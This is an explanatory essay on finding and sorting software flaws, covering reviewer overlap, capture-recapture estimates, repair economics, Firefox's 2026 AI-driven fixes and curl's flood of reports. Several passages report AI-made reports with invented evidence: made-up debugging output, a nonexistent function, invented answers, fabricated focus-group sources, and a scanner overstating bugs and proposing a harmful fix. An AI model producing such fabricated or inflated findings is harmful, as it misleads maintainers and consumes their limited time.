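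In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the weak tester lowered the team's completion rate but made the team look more efficient. The team produced more code for each unit of text it processed, and its costs fell. The tester failed to identify defects accurately, so it sent less work back to the engineer. A manager who looked only at efficiency would have preferred the worse team. Some teams made up entirely of models slightly too weak for the task also looked efficient, and wrote large amounts of code without completing any of the six functions.

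These results show how a weak part can escape notice, but they don't test Tao's claim, which is about people who relax because another part is strong. A direct test would take owners with the same weak part, give only some of them a strong part as well, and compare what the two groups leave unguarded.

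## Why do findings add up, and when do they stop?

Findings add up because correct reports can't contradict each other and each flaw usually needs its own repair. After the library's programmer fixes the password-reset page, the report about the error page is as useful as before.

The argument assumes that critics find different flaws, that the value of one repair doesn't depend on the others, and that the flaws are few enough for repairs to make a difference. Each assumption sometimes fails, but that doesn't always put the critics at a disadvantage.

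### Reviewers who find the same flaws

Some of the best data on overlap come from usability testing, in which researchers look for features of a product that confuse its users. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) analysed 11 studies. In five, experimenters watched people use a product, and in the other six, evaluators checked an interface against a list of established principles.

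Suppose an interface has *N* problems and one evaluator finds any given problem with probability λ. By the formula for a parallel system, at least one of *i* independent evaluators finds it with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ. Adding this up over all *N* problems gives the expected number of different problems found:

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ).

This holds only if the evaluators work independently. The problems may be related, because expected values add up whether or not they are.

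Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to each study and got averages of λ = 0.31 and *N* = 41. With those values, it gives:

| Evaluators | Different problems found | New problems from the last evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 34.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 0.05 |

Every evaluator reports about 13 true problems, but returns diminish from the start because each contributes 31% fewer new ones than the evaluator before. Nielsen and Landauer considered a fairly large project in which finding a problem is worth $15,000 and an extra evaluator costs $600. The sixteenth evaluator finds a new problem about one time in twenty, so adding that evaluator is worth about $730 on average, which still covers the cost. The ratio of benefits to costs is highest at about four evaluators.

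The formula is too optimistic when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.6 probability of finding each flaw in the easy half of a program's flaws, and a 0.02 probability for each flaw in the hard half. The average is still 0.31, but five reviewers will find about 99% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall, where the formula predicts 84%. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that the popular rule among designers, that five users reveal 85% of a product's problems, applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users.

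### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The library's programmer learns nothing new about the error page from a duplicate report, but the number of duplicates helps her estimate how many flaws are left. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch is marked.

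Suppose Ann finds 20 flaws in the booking program, Ben finds 15 without seeing Ann's list, and 6 flaws are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Ann's 20, or 30%. If Ben's detection rate is also 30% for the program as a whole, then Ben's 15 flaws are 30% of the total, which must be 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the number shared:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50.

Ann and Ben have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain unseen. Nielsen and Landauer's equations for two evaluators give a total of 51 flaws instead of 50, because they use the average number found, 17.5, for both people.

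The estimate is rough with so few reviewers. Nielsen and Landauer's estimates of the total had a standard deviation of 21% when based on four people, 9% with six and 5% with ten.

A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate if Ann and Ben are both more likely to find easy flaws than hard ones. Suppose the program has 32 easy flaws and 120 hard ones. Ann finds each easy flaw with probability 1/2 and each hard one with probability 1/30, while Ben finds them with probabilities 3/8 and 1/40. On average, Ann then finds 16 + 4 = 20 flaws and Ben finds 12 + 3 = 15, exactly as before. They share, on average, 6 easy flaws and a tenth of a hard one. The estimate comes to about 49, but the program has 152 flaws. The large overlap shows only that Ann and Ben have found many of the flaws that people like them find.

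In a small example from one of the studies, three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. The curve levelled off at 12 problems for the evaluators without usability training and at 16 for the specialists. An estimate from the untrained group alone would have missed a quarter of the problems the specialists could find.

The estimate will instead be too high if Ann looks mainly at the login code and Ben mainly at the loan records, because they will find few of the same flaws even if the program has few in total.

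### Large crowds and shared tools

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders for reporting genuine flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty schemes on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations. The number of rewarded findings was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. A scheme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.14 times as many findings, which looks like increasing returns.

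But this figure compares different schemes. A scheme with more researchers may cover more software or pay better, so the figure doesn't show what one more researcher would add to a given scheme. Maillart and colleagues found diminishing returns within schemes. Discoveries peaked in the first weeks and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate after ten months was about 40% of the rate after one month. An individual's chance of finding another flaw in the same scheme fell much faster, and higher rewards for later flaws didn't make up for it. Some of the decline came from researchers leaving for newly launched schemes, where easy flaws were still available, so flaws running out doesn't explain all of it.

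Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another. Each finds what their particular skills and habits of thought can reveal, then struggles to find more. Maillart and colleagues advise organisations to recruit newcomers instead of trying harder to keep researchers who have already done well.

That advice depends on newcomers being different. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of the known errors in the book concerned. Readers with large language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and he insists on checking every one himself. A random sample indicated that the "vast majority" of errors reported in recent weeks were repeats.

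Repeats on this scale can occur because readers have found nearly all the errors or because they keep finding the same subset. Suppose a book has 41 errors and a hundred readers each report 31% of them, which makes about 1,270 true reports. If the readers search independently, they almost certainly find all 41 errors, and 97% of the reports are duplicates. If they all run the same tool and get the same results, they find 13 errors, and 99% of the reports are duplicates. An author who corrects every reported error will have a clean book in the first case and a book with 28 errors in the second, even though the share of duplicates is nearly the same.

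Shared tools are certainly part of the explanation in software. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives them as the reason for duplicate reports at curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Critics who work differently overlap less. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* compares an AI model's findings in the Firefox browser with those of fuzzing, which feeds software many unexpected inputs to make it crash. Some of the model's less serious findings were a kind that fuzzing traditionally catches, but the model also found classes of logical error that fuzzing had missed.

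Knuth's updated lists should reduce the duplicates, since readers can check whether an error is already known. A security team can't safely publish a list of flaws it hasn't fixed. Mozilla restricts access to reports of security flaws until most users have received the fix (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), so outsiders may spend days on a flaw its developers already know about.

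### Repairs that depend on one another

Even when every finding is new, the repairs may not all be worth the same amount. Suppose a program has ten flaws, an attacker finds each one independently with probability 0.2, and any one is enough for a break-in. The program survives only if the attacker misses all ten, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.

| Flaws left | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest repair |
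|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | – |
| 9 | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The last repair raises the chance of survival more than seven times as much as the first, although the flaws are identical. Economists call such goods complements, because each is worth more to somebody who already has the others. Each repair multiplies the chance of survival by 1.25, so the effects of repairs don't add up in the chance itself but in its natural logarithm, which rises by 0.223 with each repair.

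A manager who judged the work by its early results might give up too soon. The first three repairs raise the chance of survival only from 0.107 to 0.210, and the remaining seven raise it to 1.

Overlap makes later reviewers less useful, and complementary repairs make them more useful. To see how the effects combine, suppose each reviewer finds each of the ten flaws with probability 0.31 and the blue team repairs everything they find. After *i* reviewers, a given flaw is still there with probability 0.69ⁱ, so the program survives with probability (1 − 0.2 × 0.69ⁱ)¹⁰:

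| Reviewers | Chance of survival | Gain from the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | – |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.099 |

The second reviewer finds fewer new flaws than the first but does more for security. After that, overlap gradually wins.

Some flaws do harm only in combination, which makes their repairs substitutes. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that displays web pages is still inside the sandbox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers try to combine such a flaw with one in the sandbox to get out. In reliability theory, the display code and the sandbox form a two-member cut set, because the system fails when both do. If there is only one flaw of each kind, repairing either one stops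 the attack, and repairing the other adds nothing for the moment.

When there are several flaws of each kind, the value of a repair depends on which other flaws remain. Three display flaws and two sandbox flaws make six combinations. Repairing a display flaw removes two of them, and repairing a sandbox flaw removes three. But an attacker needs only one surviving combination, so the blue team has to repair either all the display flaws or all the sandbox flaws.

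Nobody can do this calculation for a real browser, because it requires knowing the undiscovered flaws as well. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, staff instead assume that any flaw with certain symptoms, such as the use of memory the program has already released, could be exploited with enough effort, and they generally don't build an attack to check. They also repair moderate and minor flaws, partly as an extra layer of defence. This is a practical argument for Tao's view that a trivial finding is worth having beside a serious one, because it may be the missing half of a combination.

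Sometimes a single repair deals with many findings. Outside researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of sandbox escapes that worked by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design so that the privileged part of the browser freezes these templates by default. When its staff later read the logs of an AI model searching for flaws, they saw that the new design had blocked many attempts at the same kind of escape. The early reports were valuable because together they revealed a pattern, but after the design changed, another report of the same kind would have had no value.

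Repairs can also create flaws. Nielsen and Landauer note that changing a design often introduces new usability problems, so they recommend testing early versions less thoroughly. If each repair creates a new flaw with probability *r*, clearing *N* flaws takes N/(1 − r) repairs on average. Ten flaws take 12.5 repairs when *r* is 0.2 and 20 when it is 0.5, and the work never ends when *r* is 1. These figures assume the new flaws are no worse than the old ones, which is a poor assumption when the original flaw was trivial and the repair touches important code.

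### Sparse or dense?

The value of repairs also depends on how many flaws a program has. Suppose an attacker knows one of them, picked at random, and the blue team independently finds and repairs ten. If the program has 20 flaws, the blue team has a 50% chance of repairing the one the attacker knows. If it has 1,000, the chance is 1%.

The security analyst Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces the number left if they are sparse, but makes practically no difference if they are dense. In a 2014 speech, he proposed that the US government buy up flaws at ten times any competing price and make them public, a plan that makes sense only if the supply can run low.

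In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla searched a database of published flaws for signs that discovery was reducing the number left, and found little evidence of it. Publishing a flaw also lets attackers use it against anyone who is slow to install the fix. If there are always more flaws to find, and attackers would probably not have found the published one themselves, the search may do more harm than good.

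Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They separated flaws present in the code at the start of the study from flaws introduced by later changes. Over seven and a half years, people reported the old flaws less and less often, as one would expect if the supply was shrinking. It shrank slowly, though, and most of the flaws reported in that time were old.

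Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argued in a 2014 essay that flaws seemed to be plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. When one person finds a flaw, someone else is likely to find it soon or to have just found it. The shared taste that misled Ann and Ben helps the blue team here. If attackers and reviewers are drawn to the same easy flaws, reviewers will repair the ones attackers would have used, even in a program with thousands of others. Geer's question is therefore better asked about the flaws an attacker could find with a worthwhile amount of effort than about all the flaws in a program.

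### Firefox in 2026

In 2025, Mozilla released about 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox each month. This steady rate suggests that Firefox had too many flaws for the fixes to deplete. In February 2026, Mozilla began using AI models from Anthropic to search for flaws. The number of fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, and to 423 in April, more than in all of 2025.

Of the flaws Mozilla fixed in April, 271 had been found by Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, in its first evaluation. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third each with the same model, with other models and by other means such as fuzzing. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the flaws it later described publicly had been in the browser for 15 years, and another for 20.

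The steady rate of discovery in 2025 therefore reflected how hard people were looking and what tools they had, not how many flaws there were. This makes discovery rates weaker evidence of how many flaws exist, even when a falling rate seems to show that few are left. One of the world's most closely examined programs still had many flaws relative to the number that people had been finding.

Mozilla nevertheless wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would now be able to find them all. It reasoned that people had designed Firefox in modules so that they could understand it, and that an elite human researcher could have found everything the model found. Easier discovery also takes away an old advantage of attackers, who could spend months looking for one flaw. Two weeks later, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the defects.

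Maillart and colleagues had argued that people will always find more flaws if they have enough resources. They started from an old result in software testing: the testing time needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate developers will accept. To bring the chance of failure down to one in a billion, developers have to run about a billion tests. This argument is compatible with the number of flaws being finite, because there can still be more flaws than anybody will pay to find. The price of finding them changed in 2026.

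It is harder to say whether the supply of flaws in Firefox is now shrinking. By November, another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This count is hard to compare with the earlier 271, because the models may have looked in different places, Mozilla had repaired many other flaws in between, and its developers had added new code. If the two models had searched the same program and each had found the same share of the flaws left in it, the fall from 271 to 81 would imply a share of about 70%, a starting total of 387 and only 35 flaws still to find. Even then, the estimate of 35 would be too low, because easy flaws are found first.

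The published totals don't form a usable series either. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security repairs in a single release in October, far fewer than April's total but far more than in any month of 2025. Releases have come faster since September, so each covers a shorter period. Mozilla also now gives each flaw its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whereas in April it grouped 316 flaws under three entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

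Other companies saw similar increases, so Firefox wasn't unusually badly written. According to Stenberg, Chrome's repairs rose from 30 to 127 in the spring 2026 updates and Apple's from 20 to at least 52, while Oracle repaired at least 450 flaws. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Chrome repaired a record 429 flaws in June.

The severity of new findings may be a better sign than their number that flaws are running out. Stenberg observes that new findings tend to be less serious and expects the wave to slow eventually, which fits the idea that the worst flaws are running out. But Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. Both can be true, since Google compared flaws found by AI with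 flaws found by people, while Stenberg compared recent findings with earlier ones.

When every flaw needs its own repair, the repairs also take a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. By November, according to 何, security repairs took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering work, up from about 10% a year earlier.

How long this lasts depends on how fast new flaws arrive. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month, and each month the red team finds a fixed share of all the flaws present, which the blue team repairs. The number left after each month's repairs settles at 380 if the share is 5%, and at 20 if it is 50%. A good enough search can therefore keep the number of flaws low for as long as it continues. But the number left is proportional to the number arriving, so if developers produce code three times as fast, with as many flaws per line,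 three times as many flaws will be left. Mozilla also sees a risk that code written by AI could become too complex for people to understand, and so gain flaws faster than anybody can find them. In May, its engineers planned to have AI models check each change to Firefox as it arrived.

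## What do weak reports cost the people who read them?

The library's programmer can't know whether a report is true until she has spent time on it. Suppose a report takes *c* hours to check, is true with probability *p*, and would save the library *V* hours of trouble if true, after allowing for the repair. On average, checking it is worthwhile if

pV > c.

If a report takes two hours to check and has a 5% chance of being true, the reader should check it if catching the flaw would save the library more than 40 hours. A duplicate saves no time, but she may not recognise it until she has read it.

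A reader who checks many similar reports spends an average of c/p hours for each true one, where c is the hours it takes to check a report and p is the fraction of reports that are true. If each check takes two hours, she spends 40 hours per true report when 5% are true and about 13 when 15% are.

The test assumes she has time for every report that passes it. If she doesn't, each report also takes time she could have used for something else, such as reading a better report. She gets the most from a fixed number of hours by starting with the reports with the highest expected value per hour of checking, pV/c.

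### Forty poor reports and a serious one

Suppose 41 reports are waiting, each takes two hours, and the programmer has ten hours a week for them. Forty of the reports are poor, and each of those has a 5% chance of being true and would save 100 hours if it is. The last to arrive is the report about the password-reset page, which has a 50% chance of being true and would save 1,000 hours if it is. All 41 pass the test, since a poor report is worth 5 hours on average and the serious one is worth 500.

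If she reads them in order of arrival, the poor reports take eight weeks. Suppose the reset page really is broken, and each week there is a 2% chance that a stranger finds the flaw and uses it. By the time she opens the report about it, there is a 15% chance that somebody has already broken in. Reading that report first would have delayed the other forty by two hours.

She may also lose patience. If each poor report brings a 5% chance that she stops reading them altogether, the chance that she never reaches the serious one is 87%.

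The delay gets worse if reports arrive faster than she can read them. If six arrive each week and she has time to read five, the backlog grows by one a week, and after a year a new report waits more than ten weeks.

### curl's bug bounty

The curl project has documented the burden of weak reports better than any other. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. At that scale, *V* is very large for a serious flaw, so even a report with a small chance of being true may pass the test, but the project has struggled with a shortage of time.

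curl began paying for reports of vulnerabilities in April 2019. By January 2024 it had received 415, of which the maintainers confirmed 64, or 15%. Another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the remaining 66% described neither. An earlier count, for the two years to March 2022, was 17 out of 129, or 13%, so the rate of "north of 15%" that Stenberg later gave for these years is slightly generous. At first the bad reports did little harm because the maintainers could spot and discard them quickly.

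Language models made bad reports take longer to reject. In December 2023, a user described a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He asked the user about it, got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. He described the problem as "better crap is worse". In the model's terms, *c* had risen and *p* had not. Security reports also take precedence over nearly all other work, so a false one can delay the fix for a bug that affects users.

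In 2025 *p* fell too. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of July, about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. "Slop" is his word for worthless AI-made text. Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each. Stenberg worked on curl full time and could spare the time, but some colleagues might have had only three hours a week for the project.

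Each report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 working hours. If 15% of reports were confirmed, that came to 10 to 80 hours for each genuine vulnerability, and if 5% were, 30 to 240 hours. Over its lifetime the bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At $40 an hour, even 30 hours of a programmer's time would cost $1,200, which is more than the average reward. The Internet Bug Bounty, a separate organisation, had paid the rewards for years, while the maintainers read all the reports.

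Some of the reports were elaborate fakes. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes one from May 2025 that included a demonstration of the attack and the output of a debugging session. The function said to be at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was made up. Stenberg said he had spent far too long on the report.

Recognisable slop can't explain the whole decline, however. It made up about 20% of reports in 2025, and leaving it out would have raised the confirmation rate only from 5% to about 6%. The number of reports also grew to between two and two and a half times the 2024 figure. With the same number of genuine reports, this growth would have cut the rate from 15% to between 6% and 7.5%. The rate was below 5% by the end of the year, so the number of genuine reports had probably fallen too. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many reporters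 who didn't mention using it, and that researchers had already found the easy flaws.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but GitHub's reporting system proved unsuitable. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards.

### Better reports and more work

The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop had stopped, the confirmation rate was back to 15 or 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all the reports involved AI.

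Ending the rewards may have discouraged people hoping for easy money, but it can't explain why the number of reports doubled. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed". The improvement came a month after the rewards ended and coincided with better tools, which supports his explanation.

Higher precision made each finding cheaper but increased the total work, because somebody has to repair every genuine flaw. For each one, Stenberg writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, and drafts a public advisory. Suppose a report takes four working hours to check, and a confirmed vulnerability takes another 20 to repair and announce. The 20 is a guess, but the volumes and rates are roughly curl's:

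| | Reports a week | Confirmed | Hours checking | Hours repairing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | 14 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 28 | 21 | 49 |

The checking time per genuine vulnerability falls from 80 hours to 27, while the weekly workload nearly triples. A perfect filter that removed every unconfirmed report without taking any time would have saved about three quarters of the work in 2025, but only half in spring 2026.

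By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and the maintainers had already confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities halfway through a release cycle. Stenberg, who normally works about 50 hours a week plus more at night, was spending almost all his days on reports. In *The pressure* he describes the strain as mainly mental, because the team could ignore the reports but feels responsible for software that runs almost everywhere. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to.

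The team then took July off from vulnerability reports, which showed what work the reports had been displacing. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers went back to reviewing other people's proposed changes, improving neglected parts of the code and filling gaps in the documentation. They felt relief within days. No emergency arose during the month, though Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

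In the autumn, a report of a much worse flaw than the others made the danger of such a pause easier to see. curl continued to use a piece of memory after releasing it, and in unlucky circumstances an attacker could exploit this to run programs on somebody else's computer. The team had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. It brought its next release forward to 14 October because of this one, and the other 21 flaws awaiting publication were all less serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The report included a complete working demonstration, which Stenberg calls "awesome" (2026, *A UAF turned RCE*). If it had arrived on 1 July, the team would not have opened it until 3 August, unless a paying customer had sent it.

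Later in October, reports arrived at about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. At four hours each, checking them would take 40 hours of work a day. The team decided that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only more serious ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers a little more time to use minor flaws. He hoped outsiders would share the work.

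### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities

It was Anthropic that had found the high-severity flaw, so curl joined the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email announcing 45. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
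| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scan's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct reports, and 91% if anything in curl that needed fixing counts. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought far too many of them presented bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of them, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. The team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with the spring's 15%.

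In the report marked completely wrong, the scanner recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability the report described. Tao's point that a critic's mistake takes up reading time but leaves the system intact therefore holds only while the blue team checks a proposed repair as carefully as any other new code. A maintainer who accepted AI-written patches without reading them would let the red team's errors into the code.

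The 36 ordinary bugs were real, and the maintainers wanted to fix most of them. But because they were reported as vulnerabilities, the team gave all 45 reports priority and worked on them "fiercely" for days. Two months earlier, the security company Aisle had sent curl 160 problems and said explicitly that they were not vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 25 September 2026, the maintainers were choosing which of those to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Even if a trivial bug takes just as long to fix, a correct label can keep it from displacing more urgent work.

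### Three kinds of overload

curl has had trouble with false reports, with true but trivial ones, and with more genuine vulnerabilities than its maintainers could comfortably repair. These problems need different remedies.

False reports waste readers' time, and they were the main problem in 2025. The remedy is higher precision, which can come from reporters checking their own claims or from someone filtering the reports as they arrive.

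Higher precision doesn't help with trivial reports, since they are already true. Many of the recent ones describe what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", sequences of curl's options that cause trouble but nobody is likely to use. There are almost infinitely many combinations to try, so these reports won't run out soon. The maintainers can't dismiss every low-severity vulnerability, because the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities allows appeals, and another body would then list the flaw. But they can refuse to call something a vulnerability if it harms no real user, and they have begun to do this more often.

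When the blue team has more serious, genuine flaws than it can repair, sorting them only determines which ones wait. The remedies are more people, faster repairs or code with fewer flaws. curl has come close to this point without clearly reaching it. With 22 vulnerabilities awaiting release in September, Stenberg doubted the team could manage many more in one cycle, but only one was severe, and the release went out early. The team also has to adapt most repairs to older versions of curl, and users have to install the new release before they are safe.

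The same reporters can cause more than one of these problems. Aisle's engineers, working with AI tools, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, only praises them. Their reports also made up most of the team's queue in early September.

### Why not ignore AI-made reports?

Many people who object to AI advise Stenberg to ignore any report made with it. He rejects this advice in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), arguing that most such reports are now accurate and some describe real vulnerabilities. A flaw is just as dangerous to users whether a person or an AI found it. The law doesn't require the project to fix its flaws, but its reputation depends on fixing them, and some maintainers have contracts to supply secure releases.

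The advice also wouldn't help sort reports, because every one of the hundreds curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI would exclude all of them, including the one about the high-severity flaw. Attackers can use the same tools, so somebody else is more likely to find whatever the team ignores.

His argument shows that the project can't discard a report just because of how it was made, but not that the team must read every report promptly. The maintainers sometimes wait. They read none in July, stopped again for a few days before the October release, and in December postponed 25 new low-severity findings from OSS Scanner until after the next release. Waiting is reasonable when the reports are probably trivial, but there is a risk that one of them isn't, as happened in the library's queue.

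### Did other projects see the same change?

curl was unusual in 2025. Figures from HackerOne showed its volume rising sharply while other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but those projects offered money too. Brockmeier describes a member of Stenberg's audience whose project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

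By April 2026 the change had reached many other projects. When Stenberg asked on social media whether others were seeing more and better reports, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they were. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to report had less reason to answer, so it can't show how common the change was. But it does show that the change was no longer peculiar to curl. In book publishing, a similar flood of error reports led Knuth to declare a moratorium on them.

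A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic among servers, was more hopeful about the work. Commenting on *High-Quality Chaos*, the developer said the project was clearing a long backlog of old and mostly unimportant bugs, some more than ten years old. The developer expected this to mean fewer urgent releases later, and fewer arguments about whether a bug was a vulnerability. curl had not reached that stage by 5 December 2026, when Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that 19 more vulnerabilities were awaiting its next release.

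## How can unreliable reports be sorted?

A blue team with more reports than it can read usually does better with several filters in a row than with one careful reading of everything. The cheap filters come first, so the experts see fewer reports. Every filter also discards some true ones. A report usually meets the filters in this order:

| Filter | What it catches | What it wrongly discards or delays |
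|---|---|---|
| Demands on the sender | Guesses and invented flaws | Real flaws that are hard to demonstrate |
| Removal of repeats | Duplicates | Different flaws with the same symptoms |
| Cheap first check | Obvious errors and irrelevant reports | True reports that are unusual or badly written |
| Routing by severity | Trivial reports in the urgent queue | Serious flaws that look trivial |
| Expert review | False reports that look convincing | Flaws outside the expert's knowledge |
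| Appeal | Mistaken rejections | True reports whose senders have given up |

A true report must pass all of the first five filters, so they form a series system. If each filter independently passes 95% of true reports, about 77% pass all five. An appeal gives a rejected report another way to be accepted.

### What the sender has to supply

Work that senders do takes none of the blue team's time. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security firm SRLabs, recommends investigating a claimed flaw only if it comes with a small reproduction of the fault, a failing test, or an argument that untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation. A programmer can check the first two by running them.

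A working reproduction was once also a sign of effort. Stenberg notes that making one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". It is still good evidence because it either works or doesn't, but somebody has to run it to find out. The invented debugging session that curl received in May 2025 would have satisfied a rule that only required senders to attach a reproduction.

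Requiring proof that a flaw can be triggered excludes some real flaws. In August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The systems searched open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the seven also submitted repairs for flaws they had not triggered, because some flaws are easy to recognise in the code but hard to trigger.

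Asking for sources can backfire, as GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) illustrates. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had AI models criticise its research. One critique was that free chlorine dispensers might make officials less willing to invest in piped water. The evidence cited for it was focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that seem never to have existed, but GiveWell found the concern plausible and had already planned to look into it. A rule to reject critiques with invented sources would have excluded it. Demanding many citations at the start also led to poorer critiques, so GiveWell's researchers asked for sources only once a critique looked credible.

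A limit on submissions makes senders choose, which helps only if they can tell their good reports from their bad ones. If a sender with 20 reports may submit five and picks them at random, the reader has three quarters less work but also misses, on average, the same share of the real findings.

### Merging repeats

Automated critics can find the same flaw many times. In DARPA's final, one system produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. All seven systems tried to remove duplicates before submitting, for example by comparing the chain of function calls that led to each crash in the tested software. Zhang and colleagues report that two also used language models to group equivalent inputs.

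Symptoms don't reliably show whether two reports describe the same flaw. One flaw can crash a program in several places, and two flaws can crash it in the same place. A reader who deletes a second report because it describes a crash in the same place may lose a real finding.

Attaching a suspected repeat to the earlier report is safer than deleting it, because a repair that works on the first reporter's example may fail on the second's. Under the competition's scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), a repair similarly counted only if it stopped the crashes caused by every known input for that flaw, including other teams' inputs.

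### A three-minute check

Suppose the library's programmer has 100 reports left, ten of them true, and a full review takes an hour each. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours and finds all ten flaws. Instead, she could spend three minutes on each report and fully review only those that look promising. If this check keeps nine of the true reports and 18 of the 90 false ones, the checks take 5 hours and the full reviews take 27, for a total of 32. She misses one real flaw, but the share of true reports among those she fully reviews rises from 10% to 33%.

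She has saved 68 hours, but if missing that flaw would cause the library more than 68 hours of trouble, she should read everything, provided she has time. If she has only 32 hours, she would find about three flaws by reading in order of arrival, compared with nine by using the check.

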